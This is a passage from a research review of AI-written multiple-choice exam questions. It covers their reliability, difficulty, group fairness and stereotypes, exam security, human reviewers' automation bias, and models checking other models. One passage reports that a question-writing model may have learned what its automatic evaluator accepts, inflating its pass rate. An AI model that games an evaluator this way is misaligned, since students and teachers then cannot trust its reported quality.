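The authors estimate that a test would need 116 machine-drafted questions to reach a reliability of 0.70, compared with 48 written by clinicians. With only 73 doctors and 30 questions of each kind, these figures are rough, and the plausible ranges for the two reliabilities overlap. The doctors noticed no difference between the two sets and rated them about equally clear and relevant.

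### Where the two kinds came out level

Other studies found no clear difference in discrimination. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026), 82 medical students and 46 doctors in Cologne answered 24 GPT-4o questions and 24 human-written ones on radiology and related fields. Experts had reviewed the GPT-4o questions first, and the two sets were nearly identical in difficulty and discrimination. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an exam taken by 157 German students to compare 14 questions by senior staff with 15 by a GPT model further trained on lecture slides and past exams. It found no significant difference in discrimination.

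In exams that decide careers, too, machine-written questions have been easier than human-written ones but have discriminated about as well. Anschuetz and colleagues found this for the 12 GPT-4o questions that made it into a Swiss gynaecology exam taken by 304 candidates. Candidates answered 85 percent of them correctly, against 74 percent for new expert questions and 69 percent for old ones, and more of the GPT-4o questions had no working distractor. Ouazzani (2026) also found easier questions, comparable discrimination and fewer working distractors in *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development*, a dissertation on a worldwide certification exam. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* also reports easier questions with no difference in discrimination.

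Ruiz-Mendoza and Pedroza-Zúñiga (2025), in *Rasch-based comparison of items created with and without generative AI*, found the opposite on difficulty. They placed 28 questions written by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, among the unscored trial questions of a Mexican university entrance exam that 2,263 people took. They report that ChatGPT's questions were harder, taking higher values on the scale to mean harder, and that discrimination was similar. The comparison covers two language topics, with nine questions by ChatGPT and nine by human writers.

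The only randomised trial among these studies found that human-written questions were slightly better at separating stronger from weaker students. In *Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, 258 first-year medical students each took one of two 112-question mock exams, one written by senior medical students and the other by ChatGPT, with Google's Gemini checking ChatGPT's work. The human-written questions took almost 20 minutes each to write, while the AI-generated questions took about four. Experienced examiners might have outperformed the AI by more than the senior students did.

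### Why the results disagree

The studies used different models, prompts and subjects, and people edited the drafts to different degrees. The table shows how each study's machine-written questions were made. The discrimination figures come from different formulas, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | How the makers chose or changed the machine's questions | Questions (machine, human) | Mean discrimination (machine, human) |
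|---|---|---|---|
| Damor and colleagues | Used all 30 drafts unedited | 30, 30 | Machine lower by 0.16 |
| Knight and colleagues | Picked 25 of 120 drafts for accuracy and topic | 25, 25 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Sze and colleagues | Edited all 30 drafts | 30, 30 | 0.09, 0.18 |
| Hölzing and colleagues | Trained the model further on course material | 15, 14 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| Ruiz-Mendoza and Pedroza-Zúñiga | Had ChatGPT revise its drafts after review | 9, 9 | 0.24, 0.23 |
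| Linde and colleagues | Reviewed drafts and replaced unsuitable ones | 24, 24 | 0.29, 0.27 |
| Anschuetz and colleagues | Picked 12 of 90 drafts after editing and board review | 12, 103 | No significant difference |

The age of the model explains little. The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT-5.1, appear near the top of the table, where machine-written questions did worst, while questions from a 2023 version of GPT-4 did about as well as human-written ones in Mexico. How each team selected questions fits the pattern better. The Swiss team threw away most of its drafts, and Isley's team dropped half of the questions that had already passed its judge. The dental team kept every draft. Knight's team discarded 95 drafts but deliberately did not select by quality. This explanation is tentative, because a handful of studies that differ in so many ways cannot isolate one cause.

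Whether a machine's questions are as good as people's also depends on how skilled the human writers are. The German anaesthetists' questions had a mean discrimination of 0.09, when examiners usually want at least 0.20, so the machine matched a weak set. The dental teachers, who had training in question writing, wrote much stronger questions, and 19 of their 30 scored 0.40 or more.

Questions appear to have higher discrimination, meaning they separate strong test takers from weak ones better, when the group has a wide range of ability. In Cologne, discrimination for the human-written questions was 0.27 among students and doctors together, but 0.18 among the students alone. A teacher whose class is fairly even in ability should expect lower figures than a study with a mixed group reports, whoever wrote the questions.

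### What 15 questions against 14 cannot show

A result of "no significant difference" means that chance could explain the observed gap, but a real gap may still exist. The anaesthesiology exam had 157 students but only 29 questions, and the comparison is between questions. Based on the published averages and spreads, the machine-written questions' true discrimination could be as much as 0.08 lower than that of the expert-written ones, or about 0.06 higher. A shortfall of 0.08 would be almost as large as the expert-written questions' average of 0.09.

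If the true gap were 0.10, as in paediatrics, and questions varied as much as they did there, a comparison of 15 questions with 14 would detect it only about 40 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance would require close to 40 questions of each kind, and none of the smaller studies in the table used that many machine-written ones. Adding students makes the figure for each question more precise but cannot make up for having few questions, so the Mexican exam is weaker evidence than one might expect from its 2,263 test-takers.

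With so few questions, one decision can also change the result. Hölzing and colleagues started with 15 expert questions and dropped one because better students did worse on it than weaker ones, giving it a discrimination of −0.22. Keeping it would have lowered the experts' average discrimination from 0.09 to about 0.07, just below the machine's 0.08. Dropping a faulty question is normal practice in an exam, but in this comparison it removed the worst human question while the machine's questions with negative values stayed in.

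To show that two sets of questions are equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and then collect enough questions to rule it out. Linde's team came closest to doing this. Its results are compatible with machine-written questions being worse by up to about 0.05, which rules out a gap like the one in paediatrics, at least for expert-reviewed questions on those topics.

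Asking a model to find its own weak questions is not yet a substitute for trying them on students. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared models' judgements with how well reading questions actually separated stronger students from weaker ones, and found that the models struggled to judge this. A hard question does not necessarily separate students by skill, so a model that can rank questions by difficulty, like the judge Isley's team used, may still miss questions that separate students poorly.

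### Who pays for a weak question

When the answer key is wrong, a student who answered correctly loses a mark. A weak question does less visible harm by making luck count for more. Scores depend on both knowledge and chance, such as which topics came up and which guesses were right, and reliability measures how much of the variation in scores is due to knowledge.

The table shows how likely students who know enough to pass are to fail anyway, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. The reliabilities of 0.38 and 0.60 are from the two sets in Singapore. Sze's team projects the third, 0.80, for a 200-question machine-drafted test.

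| How far the student's true ability lies above the pass standard | Reliability 0.38 | Reliability 0.60 | Reliability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly (0.2 standard deviations) | 44% | 40% | 34% |
| Moderately (0.5) | 35% | 27% | 16% |
| Clearly (1.0) | 22% | 11% | 2% |
| Far (2.0) | 6% | 1% | under 1% |

Who writes the questions makes almost no difference to the strongest students. Nearly all of the risk of a wrong result falls on students closer to the pass mark. A student who is clearly good enough to pass fails about one time in five on the less reliable test and one time in nine on the more reliable one. A student equally far below the pass mark has the same chance of passing by luck, so the average score may not change. But one student's undeserved pass does not compensate another who deserved to pass and failed. Neither student can tell that this happened, because every answer key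 was correct.

Human-written tests are noisy too, and a reliability of 0.60 is poor for any exam that decides something important. No one can be obliged to give students a test without noise, so the objection is to the extra noise that students bear to save the test maker time. The maker can often remove some of this noise afterwards. In Singapore, dropping one machine-drafted ethics question raised the reliability of the set from 0.38 to 0.45. Teachers can catch some of the worst questions by checking the results before recording marks and setting aside any question on which the top half of the class did worse than the bottom half, though in a single class a good question may look bad by chance.

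Making the test longer also works, and a model can supply the extra questions at almost no cost, but students then spend more time on the test. At a minute per question, reaching a reliability of 0.70 would take nearly two hours with 116 machine-drafted questions and 48 minutes with the clinicians' 48. A teacher without the data or the class time can still avoid letting one such quiz decide who passes by combining scores from several quizzes or giving students just below the passing score another chance to show what they know.

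## Are machine-written questions fair to different groups of students?

Luck tends to even out over a long test, because a student who loses a mark on one weak question may gain one on the next. But if a question is unfairly hard for students from a certain background, adding more questions like it takes more marks from the same students. In a large school trial in Poland, machine-written questions were no more likely than human-written ones to put girls or boys at a disadvantage. There is much less evidence about fairness across languages, cultures and family backgrounds.

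### Two kinds of unfair question

Lambert and Jones, in *STEM item generation*, asked ChatGPT for biology questions that would suit students of many cultures. One question it wrote was "A Pakistani village experiences frequent cousin marriages. What genetic concept becomes more relevant?" The science is sound, and a Pakistani student may well get it right. But during an exam, the question presents that student's country as the place where cousins marry.

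Questions can also be unfair without being offensive. Suppose a maths quiz includes the question "Lunch costs $40 and Maya leaves 15 percent. How much does she pay?" An American student adds a tip and answers $46. A student from a country without tipping may think that Maya left 15 percent of the bill unpaid, and answer $34. Both students can calculate a percentage, but the question partly tests knowledge of American restaurant customs. Dialect can cause the same problem, since "pavement" means the place for walking in Britain and often the road surface in America. A long story around a short sum can also be unfair, because a student who is still learning English needs more time to read it than a native speaker does. *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the testing company ETS, looks for this kind of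 fault in machine-written material for an English test, including content that pertains only to some test takers.

The second problem, which testers call differential item functioning (DIF), occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another among students of equal overall ability. A careful reader can spot a stereotype in a question, but DIF often shows up only in students' answers. A question that shows no DIF can still contain an unacceptable stereotype, because a student it insults may still answer it correctly.

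### Stereotypes across a whole set of questions

Some stereotypes only become visible across many questions. In *Who Gets To Do Physics?*, Paul analysed 600 introductory physics problems that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 wrote about a chief executive, a physicist, a high-school teacher, a nurse, a construction worker or a migrant worker. The physics was sound throughout, but the chief executive was almost the only person who owned anything, and dangerous situations were concentrated among the construction workers and migrant workers. Electrocution, burns, radiation and exposure to heat or chemicals happened mostly to migrant workers. In one in eight of the migrant worker problems, the person simply suffered an accident, which never happened to the physicist, the teacher or the chief executive.

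Some of this pattern reflects real life, since building sites are dangerous. But "migrant worker" describes where someone came from, and a migrant may be a nurse or a programmer, so the models added the danger. No students answered these problems, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern affects marks. A teacher who reads one problem about a migrant worker and a live wire will see nothing wrong with it. To catch the pattern, the teacher has to go through the whole quiz and note who makes the decisions, who owns things and who gets hurt.

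### How testers find a question that is harder for one group

Comparing the share of correct answers in each group can mislead when the groups differ in ability. Suppose one group has 80 strong students and 20 weak ones, and another has 20 strong and 80 weak. In both groups, strong students have a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly and weak students a 50 percent chance. The first group will get about 82 answers right out of 100 and the second about 58, although the question is equally hard for equally able students in both groups.

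The Mantel–Haenszel method avoids this mistake by comparing students who have similar scores on the whole test. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, sort students into ten score bands and compare the two groups within each band. Here is one band with 100 students from each group:

| | Right | Wrong | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70 | 30 | 70/30 = 2.33 |
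| Group 2 | 55 | 45 | 55/45 = 1.22 |

The odds ratio is 2.33 / 1.22, or 1.91. With several bands, the method combines them into one ratio:

α = Σ(R₁ × W₂ / N) / Σ(R₂ × W₁ / N)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers in a band, the small figures mark the group, N is the number of students in the band, and Σ means adding up over all bands. With only one band, this gives (70 × 45 / 200) / (55 × 30 / 200), which is again 1.91. Testers then convert the ratio into an index:

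−2.35 × ln(1.91) = −1.52

An index of zero means that the question treats both groups alike. A negative value means that it is harder for group 2.

The index also needs a standard error, which shows how much it might vary by chance. For a single band, that is 2.35 × √(1/70 + 1/30 + 1/55 + 1/45), or about 0.70. An index of −1.52 is more than two standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

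Testers classify DIF by the size of the index, ignoring the minus sign. DIF is negligible if the index is below 1 or not clearly different from zero, and large if the index is at least 1.5 and clearly above 1, allowing for chance. Otherwise it is moderate. Here the index passes 1.5 but is less than one standard error above 1, so the question counts as moderate. With the same percentages and 500 students in each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.31 and the question would count as large.

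In a class of 30, the check can detect only very large gaps. Suppose that each group has 15 students, all 30 are equally able, and the true gap is still 70 percent against 55. The standard error is now 1.80, so the results would be consistent with a question that is much harder for group 2 or one that is easier for it. The gap would have to be about as wide as 13 out of 15 against 7 out of 15 to be distinguishable from chance. Real classes also contain strong and weak students, and sorting them into score bands leaves few to compare in each. A teacher who ran the check on 20 fair questions with the usual 5 percent threshold could still expect about one false alarm.

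Maeda and Lu write that the analysis needs at least hundreds of students per group for every question. Minority groups often fall short of that number even in large testing programmes, so the check often works worst for the groups with most reason to worry about unfair questions.

### A trial with 1,201 Polish children

The fullest comparison used TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science whose organiser, the IEA, funded the research. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions in Polish for fourth-graders, then selected 96 and mixed them with 96 real TIMSS questions. For 64 of the GPT-4o questions, the prompt described the topic and skill to test and included three real TIMSS questions as examples. Half of these prompts also asked for a more challenging question. The other 32 came from an earlier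 batch that experts had rated highly. The team corrected small errors and removed duplicates and plainly wrong questions, but made no other changes.

The children took the test in autumn 2024. Each answered a quarter of the questions, so about 300 children answered each question, roughly half of them girls. The team dropped one TIMSS question because of a technical fault, and one GPT-4o question that no child answered correctly. In the table, "too easy" means a difficulty below −2 on the ability scale of item response theory, and "too hard" means a difficulty above 2.

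| | GPT-4o maths | TIMSS maths | GPT-4o science | TIMSS science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 48 | 47 | 48 | 48 |
| Too easy | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Too hard | 5 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Low or negative discrimination | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| DIF between girls and boys | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| At least one problem | 23 | 18 | 32 | 19 |

GPT-4o's questions were often at the wrong level, especially in science, but they did as well as the human-written questions on differential item functioning (DIF). Four questions showed DIF, all of it moderate. The three that favoured boys were about which materials conduct electricity, and the one that favoured girls was about staying healthy. The topic seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a machine wrote the question.

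GPT-4o also kept returning to the same topics, such as electrical conductance. One such question may give boys a small advantage, and five in one test would add up to a larger one. A teacher who uses a chatbot's questions without selecting among them could end up with this imbalance even if each question is acceptable on its own.

The tie on DIF is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 150 girls and 150 boys per question and a strict correction for running many tests at once, the study would probably have missed milder gaps. The team also checked for DIF only by gender, although it had asked the children how many books they had at home, a rough measure of family background. A check by family background might have been revealing, because the experts complained that many of GPT-4o's questions used terms from beyond the fourth-grade curriculum. Children who knew those terms had probably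 learned them outside school, often at home. The organisers also left out children who could not take part because Polish was not their first language, and awkward wording would have hurt those children most.

Differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, does not always mean that the question is unfair. Maeda and Lu studied about 42,000 questions from American state tests, which students had tried out between 2013 and 2023. Although the writers had followed the profession's fairness standards, 2.7 percent of the questions were at least moderately harder for girls than for boys of equal ability, and 3.3 percent were at least moderately harder for boys. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF from the wording, and many of the words it relied on belonged to small topics that the test was supposed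 to cover. If the curriculum includes electricity, the test should too, even if boys do slightly better on it. The sensible response is to keep each topic to its planned share of the test.

The same prediction method could help where there are too few students for the usual check, but its accuracy varied widely. Depending on the groups compared, the wording accounted for 4 to 32 percent of the variation in DIF between questions. The predictions can suggest which questions a reviewer should read more closely, but they are far too weak to show that a question is fair.

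### What happens when a teacher asks for cultural variety

Culturally responsive assessment is one way to make tests less culturally narrow, by letting students recognise and draw on their own backgrounds. Lambert and Jones tested whether a chatbot could help. They used the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, as a busy teacher might. They first asked it for 100 questions for an introductory university biology exam, then for 100 culturally responsive ones.

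Almost all the questions in both sets were accurate, but the cultural content was usually just one sentence at the start. In one question, a Palestinian engineer designs green roofs for a hot city, but the engineer is irrelevant to the student's task, which is to name the plant structure that limits water loss. The set included people of different races, LGBTQ+ people and people of religions other than Christianity, but no one with a disability.

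The second prompt also changed the biology topics covered. Ecology, farming, plants and food made up 26 percent of the ordinary questions and 70 percent of the culturally responsive ones. Genetics fell from 24 percent to 9 percent, and questions about cells fell from 29 percent to 8 percent. A lecturer who used the second set would be testing different material, and students who had worked hard on genetics would be at a disadvantage, whatever their background.

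Because ChatGPT can tailor its answers to a user's earlier conversations, Lambert and Jones repeated both prompts in two other accounts, one new and one with a history of engaging with headlines and opinion pieces from far-right media. When they asked the second account for culturally responsive questions, a quarter of the results mentioned Christians, God, missionaries or church, and everyone shown at work or in school was male. A typical question began "A Christian farmer rotates crops to protect soil health." The ordinary set from this account had no questions about evolution.

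This doesn't prove that the conversation history caused every difference. Lambert and Jones ran each prompt only once per account, and answers to the same prompt vary. The new account had no history, yet 55 percent of its ordinary questions were about cells, compared with 29 percent in Lambert's own account. Still, chance is unlikely to explain so many churches and missionaries. Lambert and Jones recommend drafting questions in a new or dedicated account, which is free and prevents a teacher's private reading from influencing the exam.

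### Are human-written tests any fairer?

People write biased questions too. Lambert and Jones cite research arguing that supposedly neutral tests often reflect the assumptions of their writers, who are mostly white, Western and middle class or richer. In the Polish trial, the carefully developed TIMSS questions produced as many cases of DIF as GPT-4o's. In 2023, Duolingo reported that human-written questions on its English test and those written by now-outdated models showed about the same amount of DIF overall, though the amounts differed for certain groups of test takers.

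Models can also adapt a question in seconds, which used to take most teachers too much time. A chatbot can shorten a long story, replace a restaurant tip with a shop discount, or translate the question for a student who arrived last month. This is the best fairness argument for using models, because a student who understands percentages but not tipping gets a question that tests percentages.

However, a machine can introduce new faults while removing old ones. When Wu and Ismaili's system gave physics questions new settings, about a quarter of the conceptual questions could no longer be solved as written. Muszyński and colleagues suspect that some of GPT-4o's Polish was clumsy because the model was trained on much less Polish than English text. Translation may therefore work worst for speakers of smaller languages, who need it as much as anyone.

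Tailored versions also make scores harder to compare. Under item response theory, an average student has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. If the adapted version is easier by 0.3 on the ability scale, and both versions discriminate well (a = 1.3), the same student's chance rises to about 60 percent. Over 20 such questions, an average student can expect 10 marks on the original version and an equally able classmate 12 on the adapted one. If each of 30 students gets a personal version, only one student answers each question, so no one can check its difficulty or look for differential item functioning (DIF).

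Giving everyone identical questions doesn't guarantee comparable scores, though. The tipping question is the same for both students but measures different things in them. Tailoring makes a test fairer only if the obstacles it removes distort scores more than the differences in difficulty it adds. Teachers can tailor practice quizzes freely, since no one compares the scores. For an admissions test, developers would have to pretest every version on enough students to put them all on one scale.

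A simpler option for most teachers is to ask the model to remove the tip, the idiom and the unnecessary paragraph from the one version that everybody takes. This helps students who are new to the country without requiring anyone to decide which culture a student belongs to. A teacher can do it the night before a quiz, but it falls short of what advocates of culturally responsive assessment want, which is for students and communities to have a say in the test from the beginning.

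### Can some students see the questions coming?

When a teacher pastes lecture notes into a chatbot to write a quiz, students who have the same notes can ask the same chatbot for practice questions. If the results are similar, those students will have seen versions of the quiz in advance, unlike classmates who study from the textbook.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested many models on 100 open-ended prompts and found that a single model often repeated its answers and that different models gave very similar ones. In the Polish trial, about 10 percent of GPT-4o's questions were close duplicates, mainly when the prompt contained one example or none. Even after the team removed the duplicates, two of the remaining questions asked for the area of an 8 cm by 5 cm rectangle.

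*New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge, 2025) is the closest study to the classroom problem. It examines whether candidates for the exam that certifies family doctors in the United States could reproduce the board's questions from public information. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 120 questions on four topics in family medicine using only public descriptions. GPT-4o wrote another 40 using the board's private guidelines and sample questions. Software then converted each question into numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar any two questions were, with 1 as the highest score.

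The two kinds of question had an average similarity of 0.56 as measured by one program and 0.70 by another. Scores varied widely by topic, reaching 0.87 on high blood pressure but never exceeding 0.47 on routine check-ups for adults. Questions from the same kind of prompt were more alike, averaging 0.77 and 0.87 for those based on public information. This second comparison is closer to the case of a student and a teacher who type similar requests.

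These numbers overstate the overlap. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that even answers expressing different ideas score about 0.70 to 0.72 if they respond to the same prompt, because they share a topic, a language and a style. Those scores come from different software and prompts, so they are not an exact baseline for medical questions, but a score of 0.70 may mean little more than that two questions are about the same disease.

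Wang and colleagues print ten questions on fever and cough generated from the public prompt. Nine have a 45-year-old patient, and nine describe an illness that has lasted three days. Four of the ten questions on high blood pressure concern a patient with mild hypertension and an 8 percent risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years. The correct answer to all four is to change the patient's lifestyle and check again within a few months, so a candidate who had practised on one would recognise the others.

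Students could also learn which option tends to be correct. In Lambert and Jones's ordinary biology sets, option C was correct 57, 58 and 59 times out of 100 in the three accounts. If the teacher had not shuffled the options, a student who guessed C whenever in doubt would have been right more than half the time.

However, the same three accounts differed widely in the topics they covered, so a student's practice set might not match the teacher's quiz. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor used ChatGPT to help write alternatives to 24 quiz and exam questions. The machine-aided questions were closer to the course textbook than the instructor's own, with similarity scores of 0.21 against 0.14, but students averaged 74 percent on them, against 83 percent on the instructor's.

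It is plausible that students who practise with the teacher's chatbot score higher on the teacher's quiz, but none of these studies measured whether they do. Researchers could measure this in a large university course by using the Mantel–Haenszel method to compare students who had practised this way with those who had not. Any question that was much easier for the first group would be a sign that the chatbot had given it away.

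Even a real advantage would not always be unfair. Wang and colleagues point out that generating thousands of good practice questions may amount to intensive studying. Students with private tutors or old exam papers have long had a similar advantage, which a free chatbot may spread more widely. Practice becomes a problem when a student remembers the answer to a particular test question, because the mark then no longer reflects their knowledge of the subject.

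Teachers can reduce the risk without waiting for a study. They can generate a practice set from the same notes, give it to the whole class, and leave similar questions off the quiz. They can also change the patient's age, the numbers and the order of the options, which takes a few more minutes.

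## Does human review catch the faults?

Nearly every guideline on machine-written questions relies on a person to review them before students see them. Reviewers can find unclear wording and many wrong answer keys, but they cannot tell from reading how well a question separates strong students from weak ones. They also disagree with one another and may too readily trust an answer labeled "correct". Software can do some of the checking, but it often makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the questions.

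### What each form of review can see

| Form of review | Faults it can find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher reads the draft | Wrong keys, unclear wording, topics the class has not covered | Mistakes the teacher shares with the model, weak discrimination |
| Several experts read it | The same, plus recent changes and disputes in the field | Distractors that no student would choose, weak discrimination |
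| Reviewers read it for bias | Stereotypes, needless cultural knowledge | Differential item functioning (DIF) |
| Students try it in a pretest | Difficulty, discrimination, unused distractors and, with enough students, DIF | Stereotypes, outdated facts that students also believe |

The instructor in *LLMs in the Classroom* checked each ChatGPT question twice, often asked for several versions before accepting one, and rejected every version for 8 of the course's 32 questions. Students still scored nine points lower on the accepted questions than on the instructor's own, so the two checks had not brought both sets to the same level.

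Reviewers on a panel may know things that a single reader doesn't. One reviewer in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* discarded a question because the guidelines it was based on were changing, and another noticed that two options could both be correct. In Hong Kong, reviewers in a study by Law and colleagues judged 14 of GPT-4o's 100 questions to be at the wrong level for the exam, compared with 1 of the specialists' 100. But panels had also approved the disputed questions on California's bar exam.

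Experts find it harder to predict which wrong options will tempt students. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* reports that experts often, but not always, identify the options that candidates ignore. One likely reason they miss some is that they judge an option by what they know, while candidates also use hints in the wording to rule it out.

Discrimination is even harder to judge by eye. Knight and colleagues selected Copilot's 25 paediatrics questions for accuracy, but when 159 students answered them, 56 percent of the questions fell below the usual minimum discrimination of 0.20, and three had negative values. In *Tell Me Who Your Students Are* (2025), three instructors rated human-written and machine-written questions about equally, and the researchers concluded that students' answers allowed a more systematic comparison.

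Testing companies collect students' answers by pretesting questions, but pretesting cannot replace human reviewers. If a question relies on a rule that changed last year, and students also learned the old rule, the statistics will look normal.

### How many faults do reviewers miss?

Most studies record what reviewers think of the questions, so the evidence on how many faults they miss is indirect. Researchers could measure this directly by marking wrong answers as correct in some questions and counting how many of these errors reviewers find.

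When two reviewers disagree about a fault, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is one sign that reviewers miss things. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Generate-Then-Validate*, Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2026) asked seven science teachers to answer 64 machine-written questions on environmental science. Kappa was 0.70 for which answer was correct, but only 0.58 for whether a question tested a given learning objective. For 11 of the questions, at least one teacher thought no option was correct, but a majority thought so for only one.

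Training helps reviewers agree. In *Developing a Multi-Agent System to Generate Next Generation Science Assessments* (2026), two science education experts agreed perfectly on 20 questions after training with a scoring guide, though reviewers who agree can both be wrong.

*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that a small language model wrote for Vietnam's final school year. It asks for the plane that passes through a given point and contains a given line. Option A is 5x − 2y − 3z = 0, and option C is −5x + 2y + 3z = 0. Multiplying the first equation by −1 gives the second, so both options describe the same plane, but the answer key marks only A as correct. Two teachers rated the question mathematically correct but rejected it for its formatting and for a worked solution that did not suit high-school students. The paper prints an English version of a Vietnamese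 question, so a copying error is possible, but if the options are accurate, the teachers missed that two of them were the same.

The reviewers could see the official answer while they judged, which may have made the second correct option easier to overlook. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to about 46 percent among the most experienced.

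Reading X-rays differs from reviewing quiz questions, and the experimenters made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than in a good model's answer keys. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes the bias worse, but the studies it covers did not test this directly. Advising reviewers to distrust the model is not enough either. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they required and could see a model's classifications. When they disagreed with the model, they were right only 29.4 percent of the time.

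Time pressure probably makes reviewers more lenient, though these studies did not measure that. Reviewing and correcting 100 questions took about 20 hours in Hong Kong, or 12 minutes each. At that pace, a teacher would need eight hours to check a 40-question quiz, and few teachers who use a chatbot to save time will spend that long.

### Can people tell which questions a machine wrote?

People usually cannot tell whether a human or a machine wrote a test question. Nurse educators in *Can AI Write MCQs?* identified the author correctly 51.4 percent of the time, which is about chance. Examinees in Linde and colleagues' study in Cologne also did no better than chance. But reviewers in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 in the development of family medicine residency examinations* were more likely to think that a machine had written the GPT-4 questions than the human-written ones.

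Such results show only that the two kinds of question are similar in style, though people often offer them as evidence of quality. If the key to the osmosis question were B instead of A, the student would read exactly the same words. The ten dental specialists who could not pick out Claude's questions also could not see that those questions were worse at separating strong interns from weak ones. A recognisable style is not a fault either. The GPT-4 questions in the family medicine study were about as good as the experts' on 11 of 17 measures of quality, despite being easier to spot.

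Reviewers therefore can't rely on style to tell which questions need a closer look, because a question that reads naturally can still have the wrong answer marked as correct.

### When one model checks another

Because human review is slow, developers also have models check questions. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, a model small enough for a school to run on its own computers writes a question. The same model is then prompted to act as a strict mathematics teacher, solve the question and list any errors. A question must pass three checks in a row, and the model gets up to three attempts to repair it.

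One question required finding where the curve y = −x³/16 + 1 has a slope of −3, and the answer key gave x = −4. The check showed that x = 4 also works, so the model added the condition that x is negative. A hurried teacher could easily have missed the second solution.

The researchers ran the system with two small models, and each time 47 of 50 questions passed. Without knowing which model had written each question, teachers judged about 95 percent of the questions correct, but only about 56 percent ready for an exam. Of the 32 faults they marked, only two were wrong answers, while 14 were invalid problem statements, which may lack a necessary condition or describe something impossible.

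In *CODE-GEN*, Duan, Nwanganga and Wang (2026) used separate models to write and check programming questions. The checker, GPT-5-mini, could also run the code in a question. Six experts then judged 288 questions. The checker had caught about 8 of the 12 wrong answer keys, but it had also rejected about 11 correct ones, sometimes because it confused the answer 2 with the second option. It was much worse on distractors, approving weak ones in 15.6 percent of questions and correctly rejecting them in fewer than 5 percent. The experts saw the checker's verdicts while they judged, so automation bias may have made the checker look better than it was.

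Chen and colleagues built the largest of these systems, for American school English. One model drafts a question and then reviews it adversarially in the same conversation. A commercial AI evaluator scores the result, and the system turns the faults it reports into rules for later questions. The system had 44,844 rules by the final run, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 questions and 97.8 percent passed.

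That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The writer had learned from the evaluator's criticisms, so it may partly have learned what that evaluator accepts. Three other models judged a sample of 100 fill-in-the-blank questions from the same run and accepted 67, 87 and 99 percent of them. The team's companion paper, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), reports that the evaluator confirmed only 25 percent of its own fill-in-the-blank rejections on a second pass. Chen and colleagues have prepared a trial with human raters but report no results, so nobody knows how many of the 9,074 questions a teacher would accept.

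Small models vary even more as judges. In *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design*, Jaldi, Saini and colleagues (2026) had several of them rate data science questions that human experts had also rated. The experts accepted roughly 70 to 90 percent. Phi-4 mini accepted at most 3 percent of any set, while DeepSeek R1 accepted at least 81 percent of every set.

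Automatic checks are most useful for removing bad drafts before a person reads the rest. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), a panel of models rejected about 36 percent of practice questions, and eight experienced teachers then rated 446 of the remaining questions. The table compares the faults left for people to find.

| System | What the automatic check did | What human reviewers then found |
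|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Passed 94% of questions | About 56% ready for an exam |
| Duan and colleagues | Caught about 8 of 12 wrong keys | About 4 wrong keys and 45 sets of weak distractors that the checker had approved |
| *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* | Rejected about 36% of drafts | 86.5% good, 2.2% incorrect, 3.6% with several valid answers |
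| Wei and colleagues | Cut 8,200 drafts to 3,205 | Most teachers disagreed with the key on 6 of 64 questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Passed 97.8% of questions | No human check reported |

Much of the work left to the teacher requires judgement. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), an account of a course with weekly tests, describes the remaining tasks as choosing which questions to keep, controlling their difficulty and fixing ambiguous wording.

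### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

A second check adds little if it fails on the same questions as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. More accurate models may therefore make fewer errors but share more of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even two different kinds of AI judge made mistakes in largely the same places.

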